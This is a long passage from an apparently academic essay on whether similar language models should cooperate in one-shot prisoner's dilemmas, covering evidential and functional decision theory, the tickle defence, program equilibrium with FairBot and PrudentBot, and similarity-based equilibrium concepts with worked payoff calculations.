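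Current models probably know less about themselves than is assumed in the bottom rows. A language model can't read its own weights, and its description of its own leanings may be wrong. This ignorance preserves the link, because a model that can't predict its choice learns more from making it. The two players may also know different things. For example, if only one of them has read the evaluation, they can disagree about $\Delta$ without either making a mistake.

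Earlier games don't always weaken the link. They can also reveal that the other player is alike. Meulemans and colleagues work through a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents, each of which cares only about the current round, so that fear of retaliation plays no part. Neither knows that the other is identical. Each starts with a probability $\alpha$ that it faces an exact copy, and otherwise expects an unrelated player. If both have defected for $k$ rounds, the probability of facing a copy has become

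$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,m_k}$$

where $m_k$ is the prior probability that an unrelated player would have defected in all $k$ rounds. A copy was certain to match and a stranger wasn't, so this probability grows as the matches accumulate. When it passes one half, both agents switch to cooperating and never go back. For example, if $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $m_k$ halves with each round, they switch after four rounds. (If $\alpha$ is too small and habitual defectors are too common, they defect forever.)

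In the repeated game, a record of past defections doesn't screen off the evidence, because a copy follows the same policy with no private random draw, and neither agent knows what that policy does next until it has worked it out. A record of past cooperation did screen off the evidence in the table, where each model has a fixed rate of cooperation and then privately draws its choice at random.

### What unfinished reasoning leaves

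A person can notice a craving before making a decision, but a model can't know the conclusion of its reasoning until it finishes, even if it knows its training and its past choices and can read the reasoning it has written so far. If another model is working through the same considerations, that conclusion is relevant to both of them.

This seems right, but a model can often make a good guess at its conclusion without removing the evidence. To compare cooperating with defecting, EDT has to consider what the other model would probably do if the reasoner defected, even if the reasoner is almost sure that it won't. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require an agent to give every available action some positive probability, since the comparison is otherwise undefined. In their twin prisoner's dilemma, each agent gives probability $1-\epsilon$ to both cooperating, $\epsilon$ to both defecting,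 and zero to a mismatch. For any positive $\epsilon$, however small, $\Delta$ is 1, so an agent can be almost certain that it will cooperate and still be right to think that, if it defected, its twin would too.

Near-certainty therefore doesn't remove the evidence by itself. What matters is where the remaining uncertainty comes from. Suppose a reasoner is nearly sure that both models will cooperate. If it defects after all, something unexpected must have led it to do so. Let $f$ be the chance that the same thing leads the other model to defect. The other model then cooperates with probability close to 1 if the reasoner cooperates, and about $1 - f$ if it defects, so

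$$\Delta \approx f$$

In the standard matrix, the reasoner should cooperate if the other model would share more than half of the reasoner's possible departures from the expected choice. The other model wouldn't share a departure caused by an unlucky random draw or a quirk of the reasoner's own prompt, but it could share one caused by a flaw in the argument for cooperating, if it can find the flaw too.

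Suppose a model has written out a full case for cooperating and is about to state its choice. Hardly anything except a random draw could make it defect at this point, so $f$ is close to zero. If the model applies EDT again, it should defect. But changing its mind for this reason would be another step of reasoning, which the other model could also take. If the other model would take it, defecting is again evidence that the other model will defect, and the case for cooperating returns. The model is then about to cooperate again, and the cycle can repeat.

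There is no agreed way to stop this back-and-forth. Some decision theorists accept that an evidential reasoner with enough self-knowledge would choose as a causal reasoner does, even against an exact twin. Others would have the agent commit to a policy before it reasons. That protects cooperation, but it gives up much of EDT's original appeal, which was that the agent judges each act by everything it knows when it acts.

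The tickle defence reduces the evidence that similar models have about each other, but it doesn't show that they have none. An evidential reasoner should leave out what it already knows about the leanings it shares with another model, and ask how many of the steps it has yet to take the other model would also take. Exact copies with little random noise could share nearly all of those steps. Two models from different companies have many more ways to differ on the last step, even if they agreed on every earlier one.

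### Functional decision theory and the same-procedure problem

Functional decision theory (FDT) avoids the screening-off problem because it doesn't rely on evidence. *Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma* (Heighn, 2022) describes a version of the dilemma with the same stakes as Lewis's, a thousand dollars against a million, in which an agent and her twin know that they reason the same way and from the same considerations. FDT recommends cooperating, as EDT does, but on the grounds that both players are computing the same decision procedure. Heighn compares them to two calculators that each show 4 when someone enters 2 + 2. Neither calculator affects the other, but if 2 + 2 had a different answer, both would show it.

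An agent following FDT works out what else would be different if its decision procedure gave a different output. The lesion would be the same, because it doesn't depend on that output, so the agent smokes. A twin running the same procedure would choose differently too, so the agent cooperates with its twin. On the usual reading of FDT, learning how often it has cooperated in the past doesn't change the agent's choice, because that rate was itself an output of the procedure. FDT therefore gives the answers many people want in both cases without relying on the tickle defence.

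An argument that relies on two agents running the same procedure needs a criterion for when they do. This is easy for exact copies. For two different language models, the answer depends on how detailed the description of the procedure is. The models have different weights, often different architectures, and will write different sentences before reaching a decision, so they run different procedures if the description is detailed enough. The same is true of a model and a slightly compressed version of it. If the description is as loose as "weigh the options and pick the better one", nearly every agent runs the same procedure, including many that will defect.

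Critics of FDT object that there may be no fact about which description is correct. Suppose one calculator adds with a circuit and another looks up the answer in a stored table. They may be running the same procedure, since they always agree. It is less clear whether a machine that adds correctly except when the numbers exceed a billion is also running it. Another machine might be built for people who write the symbol 5 for the number four, so that it answers 2 + 2 by displaying a 5. Whether that machine is adding at all seems to depend on how its users read the display, and it would be strange if what an agent ought to do depended on a convention like that.

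Supporters of FDT can reply that only the part of the procedure that settles the decision has to match. Two models may differ in almost everything and still evaluate the same short argument about the same four payoffs. This helps, but it leaves open whether they are evaluating the *same* argument when one model's reasoning includes a risk that the other's omits. Supporters could also assign a probability to the two procedures being the same, which would make FDT's advice a matter of degree. But if the critics are right that there is no fact about whether the procedures are the same, it's unclear what that probability would refer to. Meulemans and colleagues leave FDT out of their theory partly because it is hard to formalise in their setting. They add that it has little connection with today's foundation models, which estimate conditional probabilities of the kind EDT uses.

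EDT depends only on how probable the other model's cooperation is given each act, and that probability can be assigned for any pair of agents, whether or not they run the same procedure. Suppose a developer gives a copy of a model some light extra training, which changes its choice in one prisoner's dilemma out of a hundred. $\Delta$ falls slightly, but EDT's recommendation stays the same at Heighn's payoffs, where $\Delta$ only has to exceed 0.001. Strictly speaking, the two models no longer compute the same function, and FDT has no settled way to determine how much that matters.

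## Estimating the chance that the other model reasons to the same conclusion

An evidential reasoner can estimate the probability that another model will cooperate without settling whether the two run the same procedure. If it has no record of the other model's choices and no similarity score, it has to base its estimate on how it thinks the other model would reason.

The classic argument for cooperating takes for granted that both players will reason to the same conclusion. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein et al.) quotes a 1988 version by Howard which, like Hofstadter's, compares two completely rational players to two students doing the same sum. The paper also quotes a warning from the game theorist Ken Binmore against assuming that opponents reason as one does oneself. Binmore compares players who do this to a bridge expert who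 usually loses, but explains that the play was correct and would have won if the opponents had played correctly too. A model can avoid this mistake by estimating how likely the other model is to reach the same conclusion.

### Four conditions

The other model has to see the same problem. If its user has told it to be generous, or if it expects to meet the reasoner again, it isn't solving a one-shot dilemma between selfish players, even if the payoffs are identical. It also has to know that the reasoner is somewhat like it, because otherwise it can't treat its own choice as evidence about the reasoner's.

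The other model has to weigh the same argument as the reasoner. It doesn't have to accept the argument, as long as whatever would persuade or dissuade the reasoner would do the same to it. Models differ in how much weight they give to evidential reasoning. Kundu and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 mini tends to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker, and that it defects at every reported level of similarity, including 100%. A reasoner's conclusion about the evidential argument is no evidence of what a model like that will do. Models can also respond differently to identical instructions. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, by Za, Panos and Čuhel, studied seven models and found that some model families responded to the same "rationality" instruction in opposite ways.

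The other model must have no trained disposition that settles the matter before it reasons. For models from different companies, this is probably the condition most likely to fail. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models in games including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation rates ran from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 in the same game with the same prompt. The company behind a model was the best predictor of its cooperation, but the rate also fell 33-fold across generations of OpenAI's models and rose 7-fold across Google's. Ten rounds leave room for forgiveness and retaliation, so the gap may be smaller in a single-round game. Some of the gap also comes from reasoning instead of habit (GPT-5 Nano defected on the grounds that defecting is dominant). Still, a reasoner that knows only that the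 other model comes from a different company should take seriously the chance that training has largely settled the other's choice.

Finally, the other model has to act on its conclusion. A model can conclude that it should cooperate and then give a different final answer, because of random sampling or because it hedges at the last minute.

Suppose the reasoner gives these conditions probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.9, in the order above, each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. The numbers are purely illustrative. The chance that all four hold is

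$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 \approx 0.51$$

If all four conditions hold, the other model's choice matches the reasoner's. Suppose that if any fails, the other model chooses independently. The product is then a similarity value, so $\Delta$ is also 0.51, barely above the threshold of one half in the standard matrix, and cooperating is better by about 0.02 of a point.

| Change to the estimates | $\Delta$ | EDT in the standard matrix |
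|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.510 | Cooperate |
| "No trained disposition" falls from 0.7 to 0.68 | 0.496 | Defect |
| Any one of the others falls from 0.9 to 0.88 | 0.499 | Defect |
| All four rise by 0.05 | 0.643 | Cooperate |
| All four fall by 0.05 | 0.399 | Defect |

Nobody can estimate these probabilities to the nearest two percentage points just by thinking about them, so at these payoffs the calculation mostly shows that the result is too close to the threshold to settle the decision. The decision is much easier when the other player has more at stake. If the other player gains ten times what the helper loses, the threshold is 0.1, and the reasoner should cooperate even if it puts all four probabilities at 0.6, since their product is about 0.13.

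The product also depends on how the reasoner divides up the problem. Adding a fifth condition at 0.9 would lower it to 0.46, and a model could justify not cooperating with almost anyone by adding more. The usual error is to treat the conditions as independent, when they tend to hold together. A model with similar training is more likely both to read the problem the same way and to weigh the same argument. If two conditions each hold 80% of the time and nearly always hold together, the chance of both is close to 0.8, whereas multiplying the two rates gives 0.64.

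There is also an error in the other direction, because the conditions have to hold whether the reasoner cooperates or defects. Suppose the reasoner would defect only if it found a flaw in the argument for cooperating. Suppose also that the other model would find the same flaw only 80% of the time when all four conditions hold, and that it defects whenever a condition fails. The other model then cooperates with probability 0.51 if the reasoner cooperates and about 0.10 if the reasoner defects, so $\Delta$ is 0.41 and EDT recommends defecting.

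Models may also be poor judges of whether another model reasons as they do. Kundu and colleagues showed models another model's answers and explanations on several benchmarks and asked them to rate how similar the other model was to them, without showing them their own answers. The ratings were high on every benchmark, even a very hard exam where the models' answers often disagreed. They fell when the judging model saw only the other's decisions, without the explanations. Models apparently find a well-written explanation familiar whether or not they would have reached the same answer, which is a reason to lower any estimate based on the other model's reasoning "sounding right".

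### A cooperative partner is not enough

A reasoner should not raise its estimate just because it finds evidence that the other model is kind. In the worked example, suppose the other model has been trained to cooperate whenever one of the four conditions fails. It now cooperates for certain if the reasoner cooperates and with probability 0.49 if the reasoner defects. Cooperating is worth 2 points instead of 1.02, and defecting is worth 1.98 instead of 1. Both acts gain 0.98 points, so the difference between them is still 0.02.

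LaVictoire and colleagues give a comic example of this. Someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out, which would help the virus spread to other people. The virus could in principle mutate and put its host in hospital, though it almost certainly won't. This has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma against a partner that always cooperates, but nobody thinks they should infect their friends in return.

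Za and colleagues built a method that needs only five to ten test scenarios to forecast a model's choices in new ones, and it explained about half of the variation on average. The method is useful for predicting what the other model will do, but even a good forecast of that doesn't give $\Delta$.

### When the two models are unequal

One model may be more capable than the other, and then the link can look stronger from one side even if both models have identical beliefs. Suppose the less capable model accepts the case for cooperating whenever the more capable one does, but sometimes also accepts it when the more capable one has spotted an objection. Before finishing their reasoning, both assign these probabilities:

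| | More capable model cooperates | More capable model defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Less capable model cooperates** | 50% | 30% |
| **Less capable model defects** | 0% | 20% |

If the less capable model cooperates, the more capable one cooperates with probability 50/80, or 0.625. If the less capable model defects, it has found an objection so plain that the more capable one must have found it too, so the more capable one certainly defects. The less capable model's $\Delta$ is therefore 0.625. If the more capable model cooperates, the less capable one certainly does too. But if the more capable model defects, the less capable one may have missed the objection, and still cooperates with probability 30/50, or 0.6. The more capable model's $\Delta$ is therefore 0.4.

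At the standard payoffs, EDT recommends cooperating to the less capable model and defecting to the more capable one. Once the less capable model works this out, it should expect the other to defect, and defect too. Both links are strong enough only if helping is worth more than 2.5 times its cost. (Each player's $\Delta$ is the same covariance divided by the variance of its own act, so the link looks stronger to the player whose act is easier to guess in advance. Here that is the less capable model, which cooperates 80% of the time.)

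Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* gives a case where the asymmetry comes from what each agent has seen. Alice, Bob and Carol sit in a circle, and each can pay \$1 to send \$10 to the person on the right, after learning whether that person has paid. Each person's choice is still good evidence about the choice of the person on the left, which they don't know, but little evidence about the choice of the person on the right, which they have already seen. None of them has made a mistake, and they should still pay, because the person on the left is the one who can send them money.

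Finnveden suggests that an agent has an evidential reason to help another only if there is a closed chain of agents who each think their choice is evidence about the next agent's choice. With only two models, this means each must think its choice is evidence about the other's. If Alice thinks her choice is strong evidence about Bob's, but Bob thinks his is no evidence about hers, Bob has no reason to cooperate. Alice should then treat her choice as weaker evidence about his. The formal model of Kundu and colleagues allows such disagreements, since each player has its own similarity value for the other.

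Different estimates are less of a problem if the two agents can cheaply check who is right. In another of Finnveden's cases, each of two players can pay \$1 to send the other \$3, so paying is worthwhile only if the link exceeds one third. Each can also press a button that shows whether the link is strong or weak. Suppose a strong link is 0.5 and a weak one is 0.1, and Alice gives the strong link a 10% chance while Bob gives it 50%. Neither would pay without checking, because their average estimates, 0.14 for Alice and 0.3 for Bob, are both below one third. Pressing the button and paying only if the link is strong is worth 5 cents to Alice and 25 cents to Bob, before the cost of the button. If a press costs less than 5 cents, both should check, and they cooperate if the link is strong.

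The button lets a model learn how strongly the two choices are linked without learning what either choice is. Most real evidence about its counterpart, such as the counterpart's record in similar games, would tell it something about the choices as well as the link.

### Whether matching beliefs are enough

A decision theorist might instead say that superrational cooperation requires Alice to be confident enough both that her decision is linked to Bob's and that such a link is a reason to cooperate. The second condition matters because the decisions of a causal reasoner and its copy are also linked, but neither treats the link as a reason to cooperate.

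Alice's and Bob's decisions are linked only if the two have compatible decision theories and have seen compatible evidence. They must also form beliefs in ways that give similar results from similar evidence, and that neither can change alone. Sharing EDT isn't enough. For example, Alice might think that any two followers of EDT are linked, while Bob thinks that they must also form beliefs in the same way and doubts that he and Alice do. Alice would then cooperate and Bob would defect, although both apply EDT correctly to their beliefs.

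Decision theorists have disagreed over whether the agents must form their beliefs in similar ways. On one side, this requirement seems unnecessary. Suppose Alice and Bob formed their beliefs in completely different ways from completely different evidence, but happen to believe the same things, including that they share both their beliefs and their decision theory. If that theory is EDT, both should cooperate, regardless of how they formed their beliefs.

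The opposing view is that believing two decisions are linked doesn't make them linked. For example, Bob might be a program that always cooperates. If Alice believes that their decisions are linked, she should cooperate given that belief, but it is false, because Bob would have cooperated even if she had defected. Likewise, two agents who each cooperate because they think they are linked could both be wrong. To know whether Bob would have changed his mind along with Alice, one has to know how each of them formed their beliefs.

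Much of this disagreement goes away once we specify what Alice is still unsure about. If she knows what she and Bob believe, and is only unsure what EDT recommends to someone with those beliefs, then matching beliefs are enough, because the answer is the same for both. But if she might still change her beliefs, it matters whether Bob would change his too. Two language models that agree today may have formed their beliefs in different ways, so a new consideration could change one model's beliefs and not the other's. The way such models form beliefs therefore affects the probability that Bob cooperates if Alice defects, which is the probability that evidence of agreement is least likely to provide.

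### Each model waits for the other

The two models' estimates depend on each other. The evidential argument recommends that a model cooperate only if it thinks the other is likely enough to accept the argument too. Both therefore have reason to accept it if they expect each other to, and to reject it if they expect each other to reject it.

This makes estimates close to the threshold fragile. Let $s$ be the reasoner's estimate of the link before it considers whether the other model's own estimate is high enough, and let $r$ be the chance that it is. If the other's estimate is too low, it will defect whatever the reasoner does, so the link is only

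$$\Delta = s \times r$$

With $s = 0.51$, the reasoner should cooperate in the standard matrix only if $r$ is above 98%. But if the reasoner's estimate barely clears the threshold, the other model's could easily fall just below it. If $r$ is 50%, $\Delta$ falls to about 0.26. The other model can do the same calculation, which lowers $r$ again. With $s = 0.8$, $r$ has to be only about 63%, and it is unlikely to fall below that if both models' estimates start near 0.8.

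Because the models are similar, one that finds its own estimate high enough to cooperate has some evidence that the other will too. It can also treat accepting and rejecting the argument for cooperation as its two options. Both models do better if both accept, so if the other model also reasons this way, accepting is evidence of the better outcome. A model that doubts the other will take this step faces the same estimation problem one level up.

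Meulemans and colleagues treat this regress as a central problem for any agent that has to predict others who are predicting it. In their theory, if an agent gives some initial probability to the true description of the whole situation, including itself, its predictions converge on the truth as it observes more, and the agents' predictions of one another become consistent. This removes the regress, but it doesn't by itself determine which of the two outcomes occurs, since two agents who defect and expect each other to defect are also predicting correctly. Convergence also requires repeated observation, which models in a one-shot game don't have.

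### Programs that read each other

For one kind of agent, two players who each wait for the other provably end up cooperating. Suppose each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses for them. The simplest cooperative program, which LaVictoire and colleagues call CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. CliqueBot is very brittle. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld points out that an extra space would break it. So would writing "if different, defect, otherwise cooperate" in place of "if equal, cooperate, otherwise defect".

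FairBot is more flexible. It cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although it might seem that they could just as well both defect. They cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic about formal systems that include basic arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if there is a proof of X, then X is true", then it can prove X.

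Let X be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If there were a proof of X, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and X would be true. This implication can itself be proved in the formal system from the code of the two programs, so by Löb's theorem X can be proved too. Both programs find the proof and cooperate. This works even if the two are written in different programming languages or search for proofs in somewhat different formal systems, so it is a rigorous example of different agents reasoning to the same conclusion.

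FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, though it would score one more point by defecting. PrudentBot avoids this because it also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. The two proofs are close to what an evidential reasoner wants to know. The first shows that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot, which corresponds to $p = 1$, and the second shows that it doesn't cooperate with defectors, which corresponds to $q = 0$.

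Oesterheld's own work uses simulation instead of proof. If two programs each simulate the other and copy its choice, the simulations never end. In his solution, each program cooperates outright with a small probability and simulates the other only the rest of the time. If that probability is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after about twenty levels on average. The innermost program cooperates, and every program above it copies that choice.

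These results resemble superrationality but don't depend on EDT. Submitting a different program causes the other program to read something different and perhaps act differently, so a causal reasoner has the same reason to submit FairBot. Language models can't yet do anything comparable. Even a model with access to another's weights couldn't prove what the other would choose in a given game, and it would also need to know that those weights were the ones running.

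### Responding to a prediction

A model might be able to predict another model's choice without having its source code. If the other model cooperates only when it predicts that the reasoner will, the reasoner's cooperation is evidence that the other model will cooperate, even if the two reason very differently. This is usually called reciprocity. Finnveden excludes it by explicitly assuming that no agent can observe or predict another's choice, because his results concern only agents who follow similar algorithms.

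The strength of the link then depends on how good the prediction is and on whether the other model really responds to it. Suppose the other predicts either act correctly with probability $a$, and follows the reciprocal policy with probability $s$. Otherwise it chooses without regard to the prediction. Then

$$\Delta = s(2a - 1)$$

With $s = 0.7$ and $a = 0.9$, $\Delta$ is 0.56 and EDT recommends cooperating in the standard matrix. If the accuracy $a$ falls to 0.8, $\Delta$ is 0.42 and EDT recommends defecting.

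When one model is much more capable than the other, reciprocity gives the weaker one a better reason to cooperate than similarity does, because the stronger one may predict its choice very well. But once the stronger model has predicted that the weaker one will cooperate, it would gain a point by defecting. It has an evidential reason to reciprocate only if the weaker model can tell, at least roughly, whether it would. Without that, or some way for the stronger model to commit itself, the weaker one has little reason to trust its promise to reciprocate.

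A causal reasoner will also ignore reciprocity, unless the other model predicts its choice by running a detailed simulation. In that case the reasoner may itself be the simulation, and its choice would then cause the other model's choice.

An evidential reasoner can add the links from similarity to the links from prediction, provided that it doesn't count anything twice. The two aren't always easy to separate. If a model learned to cooperate because its training was full of cooperative partners, we could describe it as having a trained disposition or as acting on an old prediction about what others will do.

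### Estimates that nobody can check

There is a serious argument that the question of how strongly two decisions are linked may have no right answer, although everything so far has assumed that it does. If it has none, two very capable agents could fail to cooperate without either making an error.

Suppose Alice and Bob are programs that have read each other's code but can't work out what the other will do, because each is about as complex as the other. Bob's choice is then a mathematical fact that Alice doesn't know. She notices that they have a similar structure, or that the same training method produced them, and becomes more confident that their outputs will match. To apply EDT, she estimates how likely Bob is to cooperate if she cooperates, and how likely he is to cooperate if she defects.

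Alice can check at most one of these estimates. If she defects, she may learn what Bob did and can compare it with her estimate for defection, but she can never check her estimate for cooperation. She also can't calculate the right answer the way a physicist can calculate how a planet would move if the sun were heavier. Given her program and its inputs, "Alice cooperates" was mathematically false all along, and there seems to be no fact about what would have been true of Bob's program if hers had given a different output.

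Like any limited reasoner, Alice relies on rules of thumb that she has kept because they did well at predicting things she could check. She also applies them to questions she can't check, such as how strongly her decision is linked to Bob's. Bob has his own rules. Experience will move the two of them towards agreement on checkable facts, because whichever of them is wrong will keep being surprised. It does much less to make them agree on what their rules imply about acts that nobody performs. They could agree about all of observable mathematics and physics and still disagree about how strongly their decisions are linked.

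This claim is stronger than the familiar one that probabilities depend on a person's evidence. Alice and Bob can't settle their disagreement by waiting to see what happens, as people who disagree about the weather can.

The failure can then repeat indefinitely. Suppose Alice considers publicly committing to cooperate with anyone who commits to the same. Based on her rules of thumb, she expects Bob to react badly, so she doesn't make the commitment. Bob's own rules of thumb suggest that he would have reciprocated. Both defect, and since Alice never made the commitment, neither learns that anything was wrong with their estimates.

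In a prisoner's dilemma, experience corrects an agent that overestimates the link between its own choice and the other model's, but not one that underestimates it. The first agent will cooperate, sometimes get nothing, and have a reason to revise its estimate. The second will defect and see the other model defect, as it expected, so it has no reason to revise.

The theory of Meulemans and colleagues has the same gap. They define an *embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's behaviour is best given the true similarities between the agents, and a *subjective* version, in which it is best given what each agent believes about those similarities. They prove that their agents approach the subjective version, so the agents can stay mistaken about cases that never arise.

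### Can capable agents come to agree?

Alice could try to reason about Bob's rules of thumb as well as her own. That might help, but it takes a lot of computation when Bob is as complicated as she is, and she would still be using her own rules to judge how Bob would respond using his.

Talking removes some misunderstandings between Alice and Bob, but their disagreement can remain. Suppose Alice sends the message "if you reply yes, I will cooperate". Bob now knows for certain that Alice's program produces that message, but not whether it would cooperate after a yes. To estimate that, he has to rely on the sort of judgement they disagree about. A shared procedure for settling the matter has the same difficulty, because each has to decide that taking part is better than not.

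The agents could also rewrite themselves as something like FairBot and rely on Löb's theorem to establish that both will cooperate. This is probably the most reliable remedy for agents that can make such a change and show that they have made it. Each would still have to judge what the other would do in response. If part of an agent keeps using its old rules of thumb, the agent would also have to judge how that part would interact with the new one.

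Alice and Bob can't do entirely without conditional estimates. If Alice were already certain of Bob's choice, her own choice would give her no evidence about it. They also can't both wait for a complete simulation of the other, so at least one has to decide while still uncertain.

Another remedy is for Alice to make the commitment at random occasionally and see how Bob responds. She may discover that he would have reciprocated all along. Experiments have downsides, and an ill-timed one could disrupt cooperation that was going well. They also work much better for public commitments than for simultaneous choices. If Alice cooperates because of a private coin toss, the toss doesn't affect Bob's reasoning. She learns what Bob does when she cooperates *by chance*, but to apply EDT she needs to know what he does when her reasoning leads her to cooperate. A model that learned from such experiments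 could conclude that its choices have no link even with those of its exact copy.

The most natural remedy is to compare the rules of thumb behind the estimates. Suppose Alice thinks that Bob will cooperate with probability 0.9 if she does, while a colleague puts it at 0.3. They can't test either number, but they can test the methods that produced them on many other questions with known answers, and give more weight to the method with the better record. They could also go further and pool their methods and evidence in a single learner, so that the methods compete directly. Both approaches rely on the hope that a method that does well on checkable questions also does well on uncheckable ones. People rely on the same hope whenever they apply what they have learned to a new case, so this weakness isn't specific to estimates about correlation. One practical danger is that a learner with enough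 evidence to judge these correlations well may also have learned what Bob will do, in which case its own choice would give it no further evidence about his.

There is a reasonable case that capable agents will mostly agree even without these remedies. The best methods for predicting complicated things may have a small common core, which any sufficiently capable agent would find. Some judgements are also very hard to avoid. For example, almost any successful agent will expect its near-copy to act as it does, because an agent that didn't would get many checkable predictions about programs wrong. But as agents become more complex, the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number they observe, so experience will have tested a shrinking share of their opinions about each other.

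Meulemans and colleagues make the case for convergence more precise by considering ideal agents that initially give more probability to simpler descriptions of the world. Two similar agents take less space to describe together than two unrelated ones, because the description can reuse what they share. An agent that favors simplicity therefore expects some similarity between itself and others before observing anything. This gives such agents a common starting point, but the theorem guarantees only that the expected link is positive. A selfish player in the standard matrix needs the link to exceed one half to favor cooperation.

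Repeated contact may help more with this estimate. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report that agents built on foundation models consistently settled into stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas when they planned ahead. They attribute this to the agents inferring from their partners' behaviour whether those partners were similar to them. Two models that meet only once have no history of play to learn from and must rely on the estimation habits they already have, although current models learned those habits from much the same texts.

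## Game theory for partly similar players

An evidential reasoner's best choice depends on what it expects the other model to do, and the same is true of the other model. Game theorists usually deal with this circularity by looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies that no player has a reason to abandon if the others follow it. The standard definition assumes that players choose independently, so it can't describe two models whose decisions are linked. Several researchers have proposed definitions that can. These definitions differ mainly in what they take as given: a set of beliefs, a single number, a signal the players receive, or an agent's initial probabilities.

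### Why Nash equilibrium leaves no room for a link

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in the standard matrix, because defecting is the dominant act.

The test gives the same result for exact copies, even though if one copy switched, the other would too. The definition holds the other player's strategy fixed, as CDT does when it compares options. Letting players randomise doesn't change this, because the definition assumes that they draw independently.

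Correlation between the players' choices isn't enough for cooperation. In a *correlated equilibrium*, a concept from the game theorist Robert Aumann, a device such as a traffic light picks a plan at random and privately signals to each player its part. The players' acts can then be perfectly correlated. Meulemans and colleagues point out, however, that a player who considers departing from the plan doesn't expect the others to change what they do. If the device signaled both prisoners to cooperate, each would gain a point by defecting. Cooperation depends on what a player who departs from the plan would expect the other to do.

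In the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's *dependency equilibrium*, the players' beliefs are a joint probability distribution over everyone's acts, and each player compares its acts by their expected payoffs conditional on performing them. This applies the evidential formula to all the players at once. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if the distribution makes the two players' acts always match, but only mutual defection is an equilibrium if it makes their acts independent. Spohn's definition allows almost any correlation between the players' acts, but it doesn't specify which correlation two particular players should believe in.

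### One number for the link

Kundu and colleagues replace the joint distribution with a single similarity value, $b$, for each pair of players. Suppose that both players in a symmetric game follow the same strategy $s$, and one of them considers switching to $s'$. It assumes that the other player makes the same switch with probability $b$ and otherwise stays with $s$. The strategy $s$ is a *b-similarity equilibrium* if no such switch is worthwhile:

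$$u(s, s) \ge u\big(s',\; b s' + (1-b)s\big) \quad \text{for every } s'$$

Here $u$ is a player's expected payoff, with its own strategy written first and the other player's second.

When $b$ is 0, the other player never joins the switch, and the condition is that for a Nash equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. When $b$ is 1, the other player always joins, so the condition becomes $u(s,s) \ge u(s',s')$. The strategy must then be the one that is best when both players use it, which is Hofstadter's superrational answer.

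For values in between, take the standard matrix and start from mutual cooperation, which pays 2. A player who switches to defecting gets 3 if the other stays and 1 if the other follows, so cooperation is stable when

$$2 \ge 3(1-b) + b = 3 - 2b, \qquad \text{or} \qquad b \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Under mutual defection, each player gets 1. A player who switches to cooperating gets 0 if the other keeps defecting and 2 if the other switches too, for an expected payoff of $2b$, so defection is stable when $b \le \tfrac{1}{2}$. The only equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy is mutual cooperation when $b > \tfrac{1}{2}$ and mutual defection when $b < \tfrac{1}{2}$. At $b = \tfrac{1}{2}$, every shared probability of cooperating is an equilibrium.

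This calculation gives the same threshold as the earlier one, but it shows which strategy both players would stick to, rather than only the best choice for one player with given beliefs about the other. It also seems to remove the problem of two models each waiting for the other to accept the evidential argument, because only one outcome is stable above the threshold.

That is mostly because the definition assumes the problem away by fixing $b$ in advance, so $b$ must already include the chance that the other model is confident enough to follow. The definition also uses the same $b$ for switches to cooperation and switches to defection, but real models may be more likely to follow one than the other. Suppose the other model would follow a switch to defection with probability 0.6 but a switch to cooperation with probability only 0.3, perhaps because the argument for defecting is easier to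 find. Mutual cooperation is then stable because 0.6 is above one half, and mutual defection is also stable because 0.3 is below it. Two such models could settle on either outcome, so the problem of waiting returns.

### Other payoffs and other games

With the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, both players randomise at a wide range of similarity values.

To see why, suppose both players are cooperating and one considers defecting with a small probability $\epsilon$. It gains 2 points when it defects against a cooperator, and loses 3 when the other defects against it, which happens with probability about $b\epsilon$. Full cooperation is therefore stable only if $3b \ge 2$, or $b \ge 2/3$. Starting from mutual defection, cooperating with probability $\epsilon$ loses the player 1 point each time, but it gains 4 points with probability about $b\epsilon$, so mutual defection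 is stable only if $b \le 1/4$. Between these values, the only equilibrium is for each player to cooperate with probability

$$\frac{4b - 1}{1 + b}$$

| Similarity value $b$ | Cooperation at payoffs 3, 2, 1, 0 | Cooperation at payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Never | Never |
| 0.4 | Never | 43% of the time |
| 0.5 | Any probability | 67% of the time |
| 0.6 | Always | 88% of the time |
| 0.7 | Always | Always |

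These results differ from those for Alice and Bob, where the threshold for the same payoffs was between one third and one half. Bob copied Alice's *act*, whereas here the other player copies the *probability* of each act and then makes its own random draw. For language models that sample their answers, copying a probability is probably more realistic. It also means that a model can consider a slight change of strategy, which can be worthwhile even when a complete switch isn't.

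Similarity can also help players who only need to coordinate. In the version of the stag hunt that Kundu and colleagues use, each of two hunters gets 5 if both hunt the stag. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. Both hunting the stag and both hunting hares are Nash equilibria, so ordinary game theory doesn't settle which to expect. If both are hunting hares, a hunter who switches to the stag expects $5b$, which is more than 3 when $b$ is above 0.6. Above that value, the only equilibrium in which both use the same strategy is the one where both hunt the stag.

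### When there is no equilibrium

Every game with finitely many players and actions has a Nash equilibrium if players can randomise, but some of these games have no b-similarity equilibrium.

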